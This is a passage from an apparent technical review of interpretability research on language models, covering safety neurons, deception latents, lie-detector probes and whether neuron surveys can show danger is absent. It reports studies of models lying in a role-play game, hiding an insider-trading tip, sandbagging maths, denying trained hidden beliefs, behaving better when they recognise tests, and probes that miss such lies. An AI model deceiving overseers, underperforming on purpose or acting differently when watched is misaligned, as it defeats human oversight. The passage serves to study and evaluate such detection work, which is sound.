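The L1 penalty explains much of this instability. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activity, and the best prediction needs a total weight of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 then give the same predictions, so only the penalty can decide between them. The alternative in the last column, an *L2 penalty*, adds up the squares of the weights:

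| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, while the L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight. Suppose B happens to be 2 percent more active than A in one sample of questions. A weight of 1.96 on B is enough, and the L1 penalty is lowest when A gets no weight. In another sample, A might be 2 percent more active and get all the weight. With an L2 penalty, the weights in the first sample would be 0.98 for A and 1.00 for B, so both neurons would stay in.

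Cavus and colleagues then switched to an L2 penalty and took the neurons with the largest weights. These included only 10 percent of the originally selected neurons for general knowledge, 25 percent for biomedicine and none for web searches. Such low overlap would be expected if many neurons carry similar information.

The same mechanism affects the headline share of neurons. If 50 neurons carry the same signal, an L1 penalty may keep one of them, while an L2 penalty gives all 50 some weight. A larger $\lambda$ also leaves fewer neurons. A figure such as 0.01 per thousand therefore shows how few neurons a classifier needs for a certain accuracy. It does not estimate how many neurons carry information about hallucination, let alone how many help cause it.

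### Detection, control and localisation

The classifier's accuracy also can't show what a selected neuron does. Suppose it has picked B. Four different networks could all give the same result:

| What happens in the network | B detects the behaviour | Silencing B alone changes it | The behaviour is localised in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B drives the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only A drives it, and B is a bystander | Yes | No | No |
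| Both drive it, and either is enough | Yes | No | No |
| Both drive it, and each adds half | Yes | Partly | No |

For H-neurons, the evidence of detection is strong on question answering and weak across different kinds of task.

To show that neurons control a behaviour, an intervention on them must change the behaviour in the predicted direction, by more than the same intervention on other neurons, and without general damage. Vaddi and Vaddi's result is consistent with the selected neurons having no effect on the behaviour, but also with other neurons making up for their loss. If B is a selected neuron and A is another neuron that can produce the behaviour, silencing B alone leaves the behaviour unchanged in both cases, and silencing A and B together changes it in both, so neither test can tell the two cases apart. Silencing A alone would change the behaviour if B has no effect on it, and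 leave it unchanged if either neuron is enough to produce it.

Random neurons are a weak control for testing whether hallucination is localised in the H-neurons, because most of them carry little of the signal. A better test would intervene instead on the unselected neuron most correlated with each H-neuron. If these interventions change hallucination just as much, it isn't localised in the H-neurons. Cavus and colleagues propose a test of this kind but haven't run it. Wang and Veitch found that, for truthfulness, well-tuned edits to random attention heads often worked as well as edits to selected ones, which is a reason to expect that many apparent localisations would fail such a test.

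How much this matters depends on the developer's goal. For an alarm, an arbitrary choice between A and B is harmless as long as the alarm works on new inputs. Reducing hallucination requires control, and only a claim such as "we have checked the neurons responsible for hallucination" requires localisation.

Researchers can make the selection of neurons more stable. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for neurons linked to invented references in Qwen2.5-32B. They combined the L1 and L2 penalties, which makes correlated neurons more likely to be selected together, and repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data. They kept only neurons selected in more than 60 percent of the repeats. Out of about 1.77 million neurons, this left between 30 and 224 for each part of a reference, such as its title or authors. When they shuffled the labels and ran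 the whole procedure again, no neurons passed.

The intervention results are uncertain. Silencing the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3 to 82.8 percent, and silencing the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5 to 23.7 percent. But each condition covered only about 100 references, so gains of about six points could easily be chance. Year and venue accuracy fell slightly when the researchers silenced the matching neurons. Silencing the selected neurons gave higher accuracy than silencing random ones on four of the five parts, with a p-value of 0.062.

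Amplifying the title neurons to four times their normal activity had a much larger effect, leaving only 4.7 percent of titles correct. Accuracy also fell sharply for authors, years, venues and identifiers, which suggests general damage more than a specific effect on titles. The random control covered silencing but not amplification.

Classifiers trained on one of the five parts of a reference barely transferred to the other parts, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. A detector for invented authors is therefore almost useless for detecting invented titles, even within the same reference.

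### Safety neurons

Other researchers have looked for the neurons behind a model's tendency to avoid harmful answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of the same model, one from before safety training and one from after it. They did this for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters. If $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are a neuron's activations in the two versions at token $t$, its change score over $T$ tokens is

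$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - a'_t)^2}$$

They ranked all feed-forward neurons by this score. Then they generated answers with the earlier version, replacing the activations of the top neurons at every token with those from the safety-trained version. Replacing the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9 to 5.7 percent of the total, recovered over 90 percent of the safety performance. Doing the same with equally many random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

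The 90 percent figure depends on how one calculates it. A separate model rated the answers on a scale where lower numbers are safer. On one test, Gemma scored -8.2 before safety training, -12.6 with the copied activations and -13.6 after safety training. The score of -12.6 is 93 percent of -13.6, but the scale has no natural zero, so this ratio means little. Copying the activations recovered 4.4 of the 5.4 points of improvement from safety training, or 81 percent. Across the three models and four test sets, it recovered between 67 and 104 percent, and 84 percent on average. This is still a large effect for about 5 percent of the neurons.

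It is less clear that these are "safety" neurons. The method selects the neurons that changed most during safety training, so copying them should carry over much of the training's effect. The random neurons are a weak control because most of them changed less. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of safety training is concentrated in some neurons, but not that these neurons are used only for safety.

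Chen and colleagues found good evidence that they do. Many of the same neurons were important for helpfulness, but with different patterns of activity. When the researchers set the shared neurons to the pattern from helpfulness training, the model became less safe. The words that the top safety neurons promoted most were unrelated to safety, so someone searching for labels such as "danger" or "refusal" might have missed these neurons.

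The share of neurons also depends on the definition. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in ten models that process both text and images. They counted a neuron only if changing it affected refusal clearly more than changing other neurons did. For harmful text, an average of 88 neurons per model met this test, or less than 0.01 percent. Chen and colleagues found a share hundreds of times larger. The models differ, but much of the gap is probably because Chen and colleagues counted every neuron that changed a lot, not only those with a measurable effect of their own.

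Even the count of 88 is incomplete. Li and colleagues point out that a single search misses backup neurons, so they searched several times. For harmful images, they found between zero and nine neurons per model, although the models often refused because of an image. These refusals seem to depend on many neurons that each have a small effect. A developer who counted only neurons with large effects could wrongly conclude that a model has no defence against harmful images.

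A model's refusal rate also does not simply follow the activity of a fixed set of neurons. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined five models after training that weakened their refusals, and found lower activity in 44 to 55 percent of the neurons associated with safety. If any decrease counts, random variation alone would lower activity in about half of them. A defensive method restored much of the models' safety, although only 30 to 42 percent of the neurons both lost activity and regained it.

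### Languages with more safety neurons

Two 2026 papers report that models are safer in languages for which they have more safety neurons. In one of them, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested one model in ten languages. The number of safety neurons correlated negatively with the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, at -0.810 (p = 0.0045) when the harm came mainly from an image and -0.703 (p = 0.0234) when it came mainly from text.

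Part of this correlation follows from how safety neurons are defined. In each layer, Shi and colleagues listed the 3 percent of neurons that contributed most on harmful requests that the model refused, then removed those that were also in the top 3 percent on harmless inputs. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, each list has 300, so increasing the overlap from 280 neurons to 290 reduces the number of safety neurons from 20 to 10.

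The count therefore measures how differently the model reacts to requests it refuses and to harmless ones. If the model has a clear and consistent way of refusing in English but not in Finnish, both the difference and the count will tend to be larger in English. This would be true even if none of the counted neurons caused the refusals. A fairer test would choose the neurons without using refusals and then predict the model's safety in languages not used to choose them.

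Ten languages is also a small sample. If the languages were independent data points, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about -0.95 to -0.37 for the stronger correlation and from -0.92 to -0.13 for the weaker one. But English, German and Norwegian are closely related, as are French and Spanish, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The amount of training data could also affect both quantities. A model that has seen more text in a language may understand harmful requests better, refuse them more often and react to them more distinctly. *Partial correlation* removes the influence of such a third factor. If $N$ is the number of safety neurons, $U$ the share of unsafe answers and $D$ the amount of training data, it is

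$$r_{NU \cdot D} = \frac{r_{NU} - r_{ND}\, r_{UD}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ND}^2)(1 - r_{UD}^2)}}$$

If the amount of training data had a hypothetical correlation of 0.9 with the number of safety neurons and -0.9 with unsafe answers, controlling for it would reduce a correlation of -0.81 between safety neurons and unsafe answers to zero. The numerator of the partial correlation would be -0.81 + 0.81. Training data probably doesn't explain everything, though. On the image-based requests, the model gave unsafe answers 45 percent of the time in Russian and 28 percent in Norwegian, although there is far more Russian text to train on.

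Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, report the same trend for seven languages in two text models, but give no correlation coefficient because they consider the relationship non-linear. They defined safety neurons similarly, but used attention layers instead of feed-forward layers. One of their tables is hard to reconcile with the trend. In it, the lists for harmful and harmless requests overlap by an average of 94.7 percent in English and 91.0 percent in Bengali. If the lists are equally long, as a fixed 3 percent implies, 53 of every 1,000 listed neurons are safety neurons in English and 90 in Bengali. English would then have the fewest safety neurons of the seven languages and Bengali the most, although the models were much safer in English.

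Interventions provide better evidence than these correlations. Both papers report that disabling the selected neurons weakened safety much more than disabling random ones, which supports the claim that the selected neurons control safety behavior. Both also describe training only the selected neurons to make the models safer, and compare this with training equally many random neurons.

In Shi and colleagues' model, training the selected neurons cut unsafe answers to image-based requests from 30.7 to 6.2 percent. Training random neurons cut them to 7.7 percent, which is 94 percent of that reduction. For text-based requests, training random neurons produced 87 percent of the reduction. These results suggest that other neurons can replace the selected ones almost completely, although Shi and colleagues call the selected neurons "irreplaceable" targets for safety training.

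The choice of neurons mattered more in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Across three models and two sets of harmful requests, training random neurons achieved between 4 and 85 percent of the improvement from training the selected ones. The lowest figure came from Qwen3-8B, where training random neurons reduced the share of unsafe answers from 19.9 to 19.5 percent, while training the selected neurons reduced it to 8.8 percent.

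## From deception labels to deception and goals

Even if all 12 of the developer's "deception" neurons had accurate labels, and no random network had neurons like them, this would not show that the model deceives anyone. The argument from labels to bad intentions has several steps:

1. The model has units labelled "deception", so it represents deception.
2. Those units are active when the model itself deceives someone.
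3. They help to cause the deception.
4. The deception serves a goal that the model pursues in many different situations.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly with latents and probes instead of single neurons.

### Honest models also represent deception

Since even an honest model needs the concept of deception to follow a crime novel, finding the concept in a model is very weak evidence that the model is deceptive. If $D$ means that a model is deceptive, $H$ that it is honest, and $L$ that a survey finds deception labels in it, then

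$$\frac{P(D \mid L)}{P(H \mid L)} = \frac{P(L \mid D)}{P(L \mid H)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(H)}$$

Suppose that 10 percent of models are deceptive, and that a survey would find deception labels in all of them and in 98 percent of honest models. Finding the labels then raises the probability that a model is deceptive from 10 to 10.2 percent. A large number of labels would be more informative only if deceptive models tended to have more of them than honest models do.

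In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found many latents of this kind in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for secrecy, manipulation, "treacherous turns" and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The text that activates these latents most strongly is mainly about people and companies. For the "treacherous turns" latent, this text includes complaints about websites that add advertising once they dominate a market and about prosecutors who break their word after a confession.

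Templeton and colleagues caution that the mere existence of these latents should not change anyone's opinion of how dangerous models are. They point out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that any varied training text will contain many stories of betrayal. They think it would be more useful to know when the latents are active.

The number of such latents also depends on the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million of these, respectively, activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A search for "deception" would probably find far more matches in the largest autoencoder, although the model is the same.

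Steering gave some evidence that these latents control the model's behavior. When the researchers set the secrecy latent to five times its highest observed activity, the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. It normally claims that it has, though it can't. Raising a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Someone searching the labels for "lie" would have missed this latent, which the researchers noticed because it was active just before the reply. These are hand-picked examples with activity above the observed range, so they show what the model does when steered, not what it tends to do by itself.

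Asking the model about itself activated the latents with the most alarming labels, including dangerous AI, entrapment and ghosts. Templeton and colleagues say that this does not imply malicious goals, since the model might use the concept of harmful AI to explain that it was trained to be harmless.

### The Secret Agenda game

If "deception" latents detect the model's own deception, they should be active when it lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden allegiances. The prompt contains an invented history of five rounds and places the model in the sixth. The model is secretly the Fascist Leader and wins at once if the others elect it president. Two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The game's rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

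All 38 models the researchers tested, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, lied at least once. Six models also lied in a version about snails and slugs, so the political theme was not necessary for the lying. But in a version with teams called "Truthers" and "Liars", Claude 3.7 Sonnet truthfully announced that it was one of the Liars.

"At least once" is a weak standard, because each model played between 2 and 30 games. A model that lies in one game out of ten has a 96 percent chance of lying at least once in 30 games. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 games, but it counts towards the 38 the same as models that always lied. The researchers also lost some of their records when a website closed.

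The prompt also opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win. Bluffing is a normal part of such games, and the person who set up the game already knows the model's role. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this instruction rules out any claim about spontaneous deception. The game shows that models will lie in a role that rewards lying, so it is useful for testing detectors, but it provides little evidence about whether models lie to their users.

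For the detectors, the researchers used an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2. They searched its automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood", then checked whether the matching latents were active when the model lied. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. It may have responded to the game's secret roles, which would have been present even if the model hadn't lied.

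The small samples matter less here than they do for the claim about 38 models. A few clear lies that don't activate a latent labelled "deception" are enough to show that it can miss deception. But the test covered only a few latents, chosen by keyword from one collection, so it doesn't justify the paper's subtitle, which describes current safety tools as blind.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked latents, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Turning any single deception latent down as far as possible did not make the model tell the truth. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some concepts.

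This is evidence against control by single labelled latents, but it has several possible explanations. The labels may be wrong, other parts of the model may compensate, or the lie may not depend on a concept of deception. A model can write "I am a Snail" because that is what a candidate in this position would say, just as the chess program described by Smith and colleagues plays discovered attacks without representing them. Some interventions did affect lying. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie, though it left the model barely coherent, and maximising one labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise produced no deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that suppression might really have switched off lying in the incoherent cases, if lying depends on latents that the model also needs to play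 the game.

### What separated the insider-trading responses

The same paper reports a more encouraging result for totals over many latents. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts in which a model acting as a stockbroker could trade on inside information. They sorted the responses into "engagement", if the model made the trade, "helpful", if it found the trade but did not make it, and "refusal" for everything else. For each latent $j$, they compared its average activity in the first and last groups:

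$$d_j = \left| \bar z_j^{\,\text{engagement}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{refusal}} \right|$$

In plots of the latents' activity, the two groups formed fairly separate clusters for both an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers conclude that unlabelled activity, taken together, can reveal risky behaviour that labelled latents do not.

However, the groups differ in whether the model traded, not in whether it lied. A model that made the trade and admitted using the tip would count as "engagement". In the earlier study that inspired these prompts, the deception came after the trade, when the model hid the tip from its manager.

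The latents with the largest differences also suggest that the separation tracks the topic or format of the text. The paper lists four from the smaller model, whose latents did have labels: "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". An order to buy 500 shares has to include a quantity and usually includes some code. A refusal needs neither, so these latents could separate the groups perfectly without carrying any information about honesty.

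With about 65,000 latents and only 149 prompts, some latents would also show large differences by chance. The formula makes this worse because it does not divide by how much each latent normally varies, so it favours latents with high activity. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report how well the separation predicts responses to new prompts. A better test would use only responses in which the model made the trade, and compare those where it disclosed the tip with those where it hid it.

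The paper tested labelled latents on detecting lies in a game but tested totals on the easier task of distinguishing trading from not trading, so its two halves don't provide a fair comparison between them.

### Audits that looked for something specific

The best evidence that access to a model's internals can help uncover a hidden goal comes from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which teams searched a model for a planted objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts and read replies did not. Because the successful team had both weights and data, the comparison can't show how much either contributed, and it isn't evidence that counting labelled units helps.

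A second audit shows more clearly what a statistic over many latents can contribute. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* investigates *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Over training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it did. The researchers wanted to know whether recognising a test also affected the model's behaviour when it didn't say that it was being tested.

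They began with a comparison of two checkpoints, one from early in the later stage of training and one from the end. A single autoencoder, trained on the model's middle layer, gave them the same set of latents for both. On each set of test prompts, they calculated how much each latent's average activity per token had risen:

$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\text{final}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{early}}$$

Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on tests of misbehaviour. On a set of *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, "Fake or suspicious content" came first and "Machine-generated text" ninth. But the same top ten included latents for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons after field names in a data format. On a test about financial crimes, a latent for sexual roleplay rose most. The ranking was a useful shortlist, but people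 had to choose which latents to follow up, and it could not show on its own that any of them affected the model's behaviour.

Anthropic got that evidence by steering the model, inhibiting 14 directions: the four most interesting latents from the comparison, six other latents, and four directions made by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another (such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario"). On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model said more than 80 percent of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. All 14 interventions made it mention testing less often, and some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 percent of cases.

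The researchers repeated this with ten random latents at the same strength. These had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned testing, and the model never misbehaved. This makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. The random latents are a closer comparison for the ten chosen latents than for the four directions made from sentences, which had different strengths. Many of the 14 interventions led to misbehavior rates between 0 and 5 percent, and one or two bad responses out of 100 are hard to distinguish from none.

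On an earlier checkpoint, the researchers used the summed activity of the four latents to predict which responses would be misaligned. Among responses that did not mention testing, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Steering the latents can therefore change the model's behaviour, even though they explain little about why it normally misbehaves on one prompt and not another.

The effect also varied between tests. Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent at most on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and misbehaviour stayed at zero on the financial crimes test. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The directions may instead mix evaluation awareness with something closer to ethics, which the researchers consider less likely but can't rule out.

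None of this shows that the model was trying to fool its testers. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Under steering, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. The checkpoint comparison found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, though Anthropic says this doesn't conclusively rule out strategic deception.

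### How far lie detectors carry over

Researchers can also ignore unit labels and train a probe on examples of lies. This should be easier than searching for "deception" units, because the probe learns from cases where the model lied and can use the whole layer's activity. If such a probe fails on new kinds of lies, we have even less reason to trust a unit whose label nobody has tested on a lie.

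Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies they had learned to tell in training. For the second kind, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models with hidden behaviours, such as doing badly on maths questions in English or believing that the user is female. The models mentioned these behaviours in their private reasoning but denied them when asked. The researchers scored detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

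A probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest scored 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on trained ones. A classifier that used the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The best of these detectors, which used the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but its task was easier because the researchers had selected examples where the reasoning revealed the belief.

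Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The first probe's AUROC on trained lies was still 0.75, so it usually ranked lies above honest answers, even though its yes-or-no classifications were barely better than guessing. The researchers had set the threshold on ordinary text, and it was in the wrong place for these models. A developer who applied the same threshold to a new model would need some known lies to detect this problem.

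A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first compared the characters' false answers with the normal assistant's true answers, which is an easy test because the prompt alone reveals which answer is false. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt. In a further test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

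The table gives AUROCs for four of the earlier probes and a new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict supplied information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
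| Facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The scores in the last column are far below chance. A score of 0.032 means the probe rated the false answer as more truthful about 97 percent of the time. The earlier probes seem to have learned to detect obedience at least as much as truth, since the two usually go together in their training data.

The new probe was trained on examples where the system prompt ordered false answers, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompts is better evidence, because its training included no such characters. Other confusions probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for such confusions, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

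Role-play also makes it unclear which answers are lies. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes as a normal assistant. Cooney and colleagues count it as a lie only if the model believes the opposite while speaking, and they note that a model playing a role might sincerely adopt the role's beliefs. A probe that does not flag a model playing a flat-earther has therefore failed by the first definition but may be right by the second.

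Obedience might also explain an odd result that Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes mostly on ordinary lies and tested them on other kinds. At the deeper of two layers, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when a model pretended to be human or misrepresented itself in similar ways, but only 0.13 when a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. Another possibility is that denying dangerous knowledge is close to what safety training rewards, so a probe that tracks obedience would rate the denial as honest.

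The information needed to detect these denials seems to be present in the model. A probe trained on half of the false denials, using activations from a follow-up question, scored 0.95 on the other half. Using latents instead of raw activations did not help. In Gemma 2 27B, the average scores of the two approaches differed by at most 0.04 on each of four tests. Superposition that an autoencoder can undo therefore does not fully explain why probes have difficulty generalizing to new lies.

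A high average can also hide a failure on the lies that matter most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. These scores combine lies the models were instructed to tell with lies they told unprompted. At the threshold in use, the detectors flagged only 9 and 2 percent of the unprompted lies, respectively. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the missed lies were subtle. In one example, the deceptive answer disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful one. Even so, a developer who saw only the 0.98 would expect the detector to catch far more unprompted lies.

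More access to the model doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors for four language models, access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. Access to more layers did not always help with types of lies that were absent from their training data.

### Why goals are harder to count than concepts

A researcher can test whether a unit detects a concept by comparing its activity with inputs that contain the concept. A goal is a pattern in what the model chooses, so the same test doesn't work. Suppose two models each have a unit whose activity $d$ is 1 when a draft reply would mislead the user and 0 when it would not. Each model scores its drafts and sends the one with the highest score:

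$$\text{score} = q + w\,d$$

Here $q$ is how well written the draft is, and $w$ is the weight on the "misleading" unit. One model has $w = -2$ and the other has $w = 2$. If two drafts are equally well written, the first model sends the honest one and the second sends the misleading one. But the unit is active on exactly the same drafts in both models, so it gets the same label and explanation score. The number of deception detectors is also the same. The models differ in how they use the unit's activity, which a table of labels leaves out.

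Setting the unit to zero would distinguish the two models, because the first would send more misleading drafts and the second would send fewer. That result still wouldn't show that the second model has a goal, since it might mislead only in games, or only when the prompt tells it to win. Under Sen Sharma and colleagues' definition, a goal would also have to guide the model's choices in other settings and by different means.

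Those means may share nothing that a label would describe. A model whose goal is to promote one company's printers might praise their print quality in a review, soften a customer's complaint, and leave the price of ink out of a budget. The units involved could be labeled "print quality", "polite requests" and "household costs". A search for deception or hidden loyalty would miss these units, which would be just as active in a model that was giving honest advice.

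Cooney and colleagues tested in new situations whether their trained models really held their hidden beliefs. They asked the model that believed the user was female to translate a sentence into French, where the form of some words depends on the speaker's gender. The model used the feminine forms, although the request never mentioned gender. On such questions, the models trained to believe that the user was male or female acted on that belief 60 percent of the time for one Qwen version and 78 percent for a newer one. The models trained to do badly at maths planned to do so on 94 percent of new maths questions, including a hedge fund interview puzzle with the maths hidden in words.

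An older model from another group did worse. It was supposed to believe that the user was female, but it assumed a male user 23 percent of the time. Its label for the user's gender might have looked perfect on the training questions, and only the new situations showed that the belief was unreliable. It would not be fair to expect the belief to show in 100 percent of answers, since a model can often answer such questions sensibly without using it.

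With a reliable lie detector, a developer could also ask the model about its goals and check whether it was lying. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will help as one of several auditing tools. They think current methods are far from supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95 percent probability". They also think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it. Such a model could answer every question about its goals sincerely, so even a perfect lie detector would not reveal the harmful goal.

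## Whether a survey of neurons can show that danger is absent

One well-tested unit is enough to show that a model represents something, but a developer who finds no dangerous units can conclude that the model is safe only if the search didn't miss any. Some researchers have hoped to solve this problem by making the search exhaustive.

### Listing every feature

*Enumerative safety* is the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Elhage and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but behavioural tests can't provide that confidence because an untested prompt may trigger the behaviour. With a complete list, a developer could make claims about every feature in the model, including features for dangers nobody had thought to test for.

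Elhage and colleagues didn't expect the list of features to be free of unpleasant concepts, since even honest models represent bad behaviour. They suggested the more careful claim that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. For example, a developer might show that these features affect how the model summarises crime novels but never what it tells users about itself. To show this, the developer would have to trace what each feature does as well as label it.

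They saw superposition as the main obstacle, because a list of neurons isn't a list of features if the features are spread over many neurons. They also warned that an explanation that works only for a narrow range of inputs is not enough. A claim about safety has to hold for all inputs, including kinds that were not in the training data.

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. One relies on interpretability and concerns models that might be capable of sabotage. The developer would monitor *features of high concern*, such as "intent to carry out a harmful plan", which should hardly ever be active in normal use, and go back to a weaker model if they activated more than a handful of times. Features that are a problem only in some contexts would be of medium concern. For example, a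 model may reasonably lie when it plays a shady car salesman, but not when it assures an engineer that a piece of code is safe.

The sketch therefore allows the model to contain dangerous features, as long as they are inactive and sabotage is impossible without them. Evidence for the second condition would come from *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. If ablating a feature stops a model organism's sabotage, that is some evidence that sabotage depends on the feature. Anthropic said none of the three sketches fully succeeds in dealing with the risk.

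### What a random sample can rule out

A developer without a complete list could examine a random sample of neurons instead. If a share $p$ of all neurons is harmful, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen neurons are all harmless is about $(1-p)^n$. The largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

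If 1,000 sampled neurons all turn out to be harmless, the harmful share is below about 0.3 percent. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, so up to about 1,000 of them could still be harmful.

A behaviour could depend on far fewer. Cavus and colleagues' classifier needed only nine neurons in this model to detect hallucinated answers to general knowledge questions. If $k$ neurons matter out of $N$, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is about

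$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

With nine neurons, a sample of 1,000 finds one about 2.6 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers, along with the share of the model that a researcher would have to examine:

| Neurons that matter | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one | Share to examine for a 95% chance of including one | Share to examine for a 95% chance of including all |
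|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 28% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 25% | 3% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.3% | 99.995% |

A researcher has to examine about 99,000 neurons to find one of the nine, which might be enough to raise an alarm. To find all nine, the researcher has to examine nearly every neuron in the model.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the researcher recognises every harmful neuron on seeing it. If labels reveal only half of the harmful neurons, a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with about 2,000 harmful neurons instead of 1,000. The labelling errors may also be correlated. If the labelling model writes "persuasion" whenever it should write "manipulation", examining more manipulation neurons won't reveal what they are.

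The figures also assume a random sample, which a set of successfully labelled neurons usually isn't. In the hypothetical model with 300,000 neurons, an automatic procedure labelled 60 percent. If those were a random 60 percent, the chance that nine important neurons all lay in the other 40 percent would be about 1 in 4,000. But the procedure skipped the neurons it couldn't explain, and the nine may be among them because a trait such as rare activity makes them hard to explain.

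### Searching where the danger should be

Researchers usually target their search. For example, they can compare a model's activity when it misbehaves with its activity when it doesn't, and examine the neurons that differ most. Each of the nine neurons has about a 0.3 percent chance of being in a random sample of 1,000. If targeting makes that chance 100 times higher, a shortlist of 1,000 includes at least one of the nine about 95 percent of the time, as often as a random sample of 99,000 would.

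Finding no harmful neurons on a targeted search's shortlist is only weak evidence about the neurons outside it. When a random sample contains no harmful neurons, the 3/n rule limits how many can remain, whatever they do, but the limit from a targeted search depends on how well the search finds the danger in question. A search built from examples of insider trading may be useless for finding sabotage. A targeted search also needs examples of the behaviour, which are hardest to get for the behaviours that matter most.

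### Features that are almost never active

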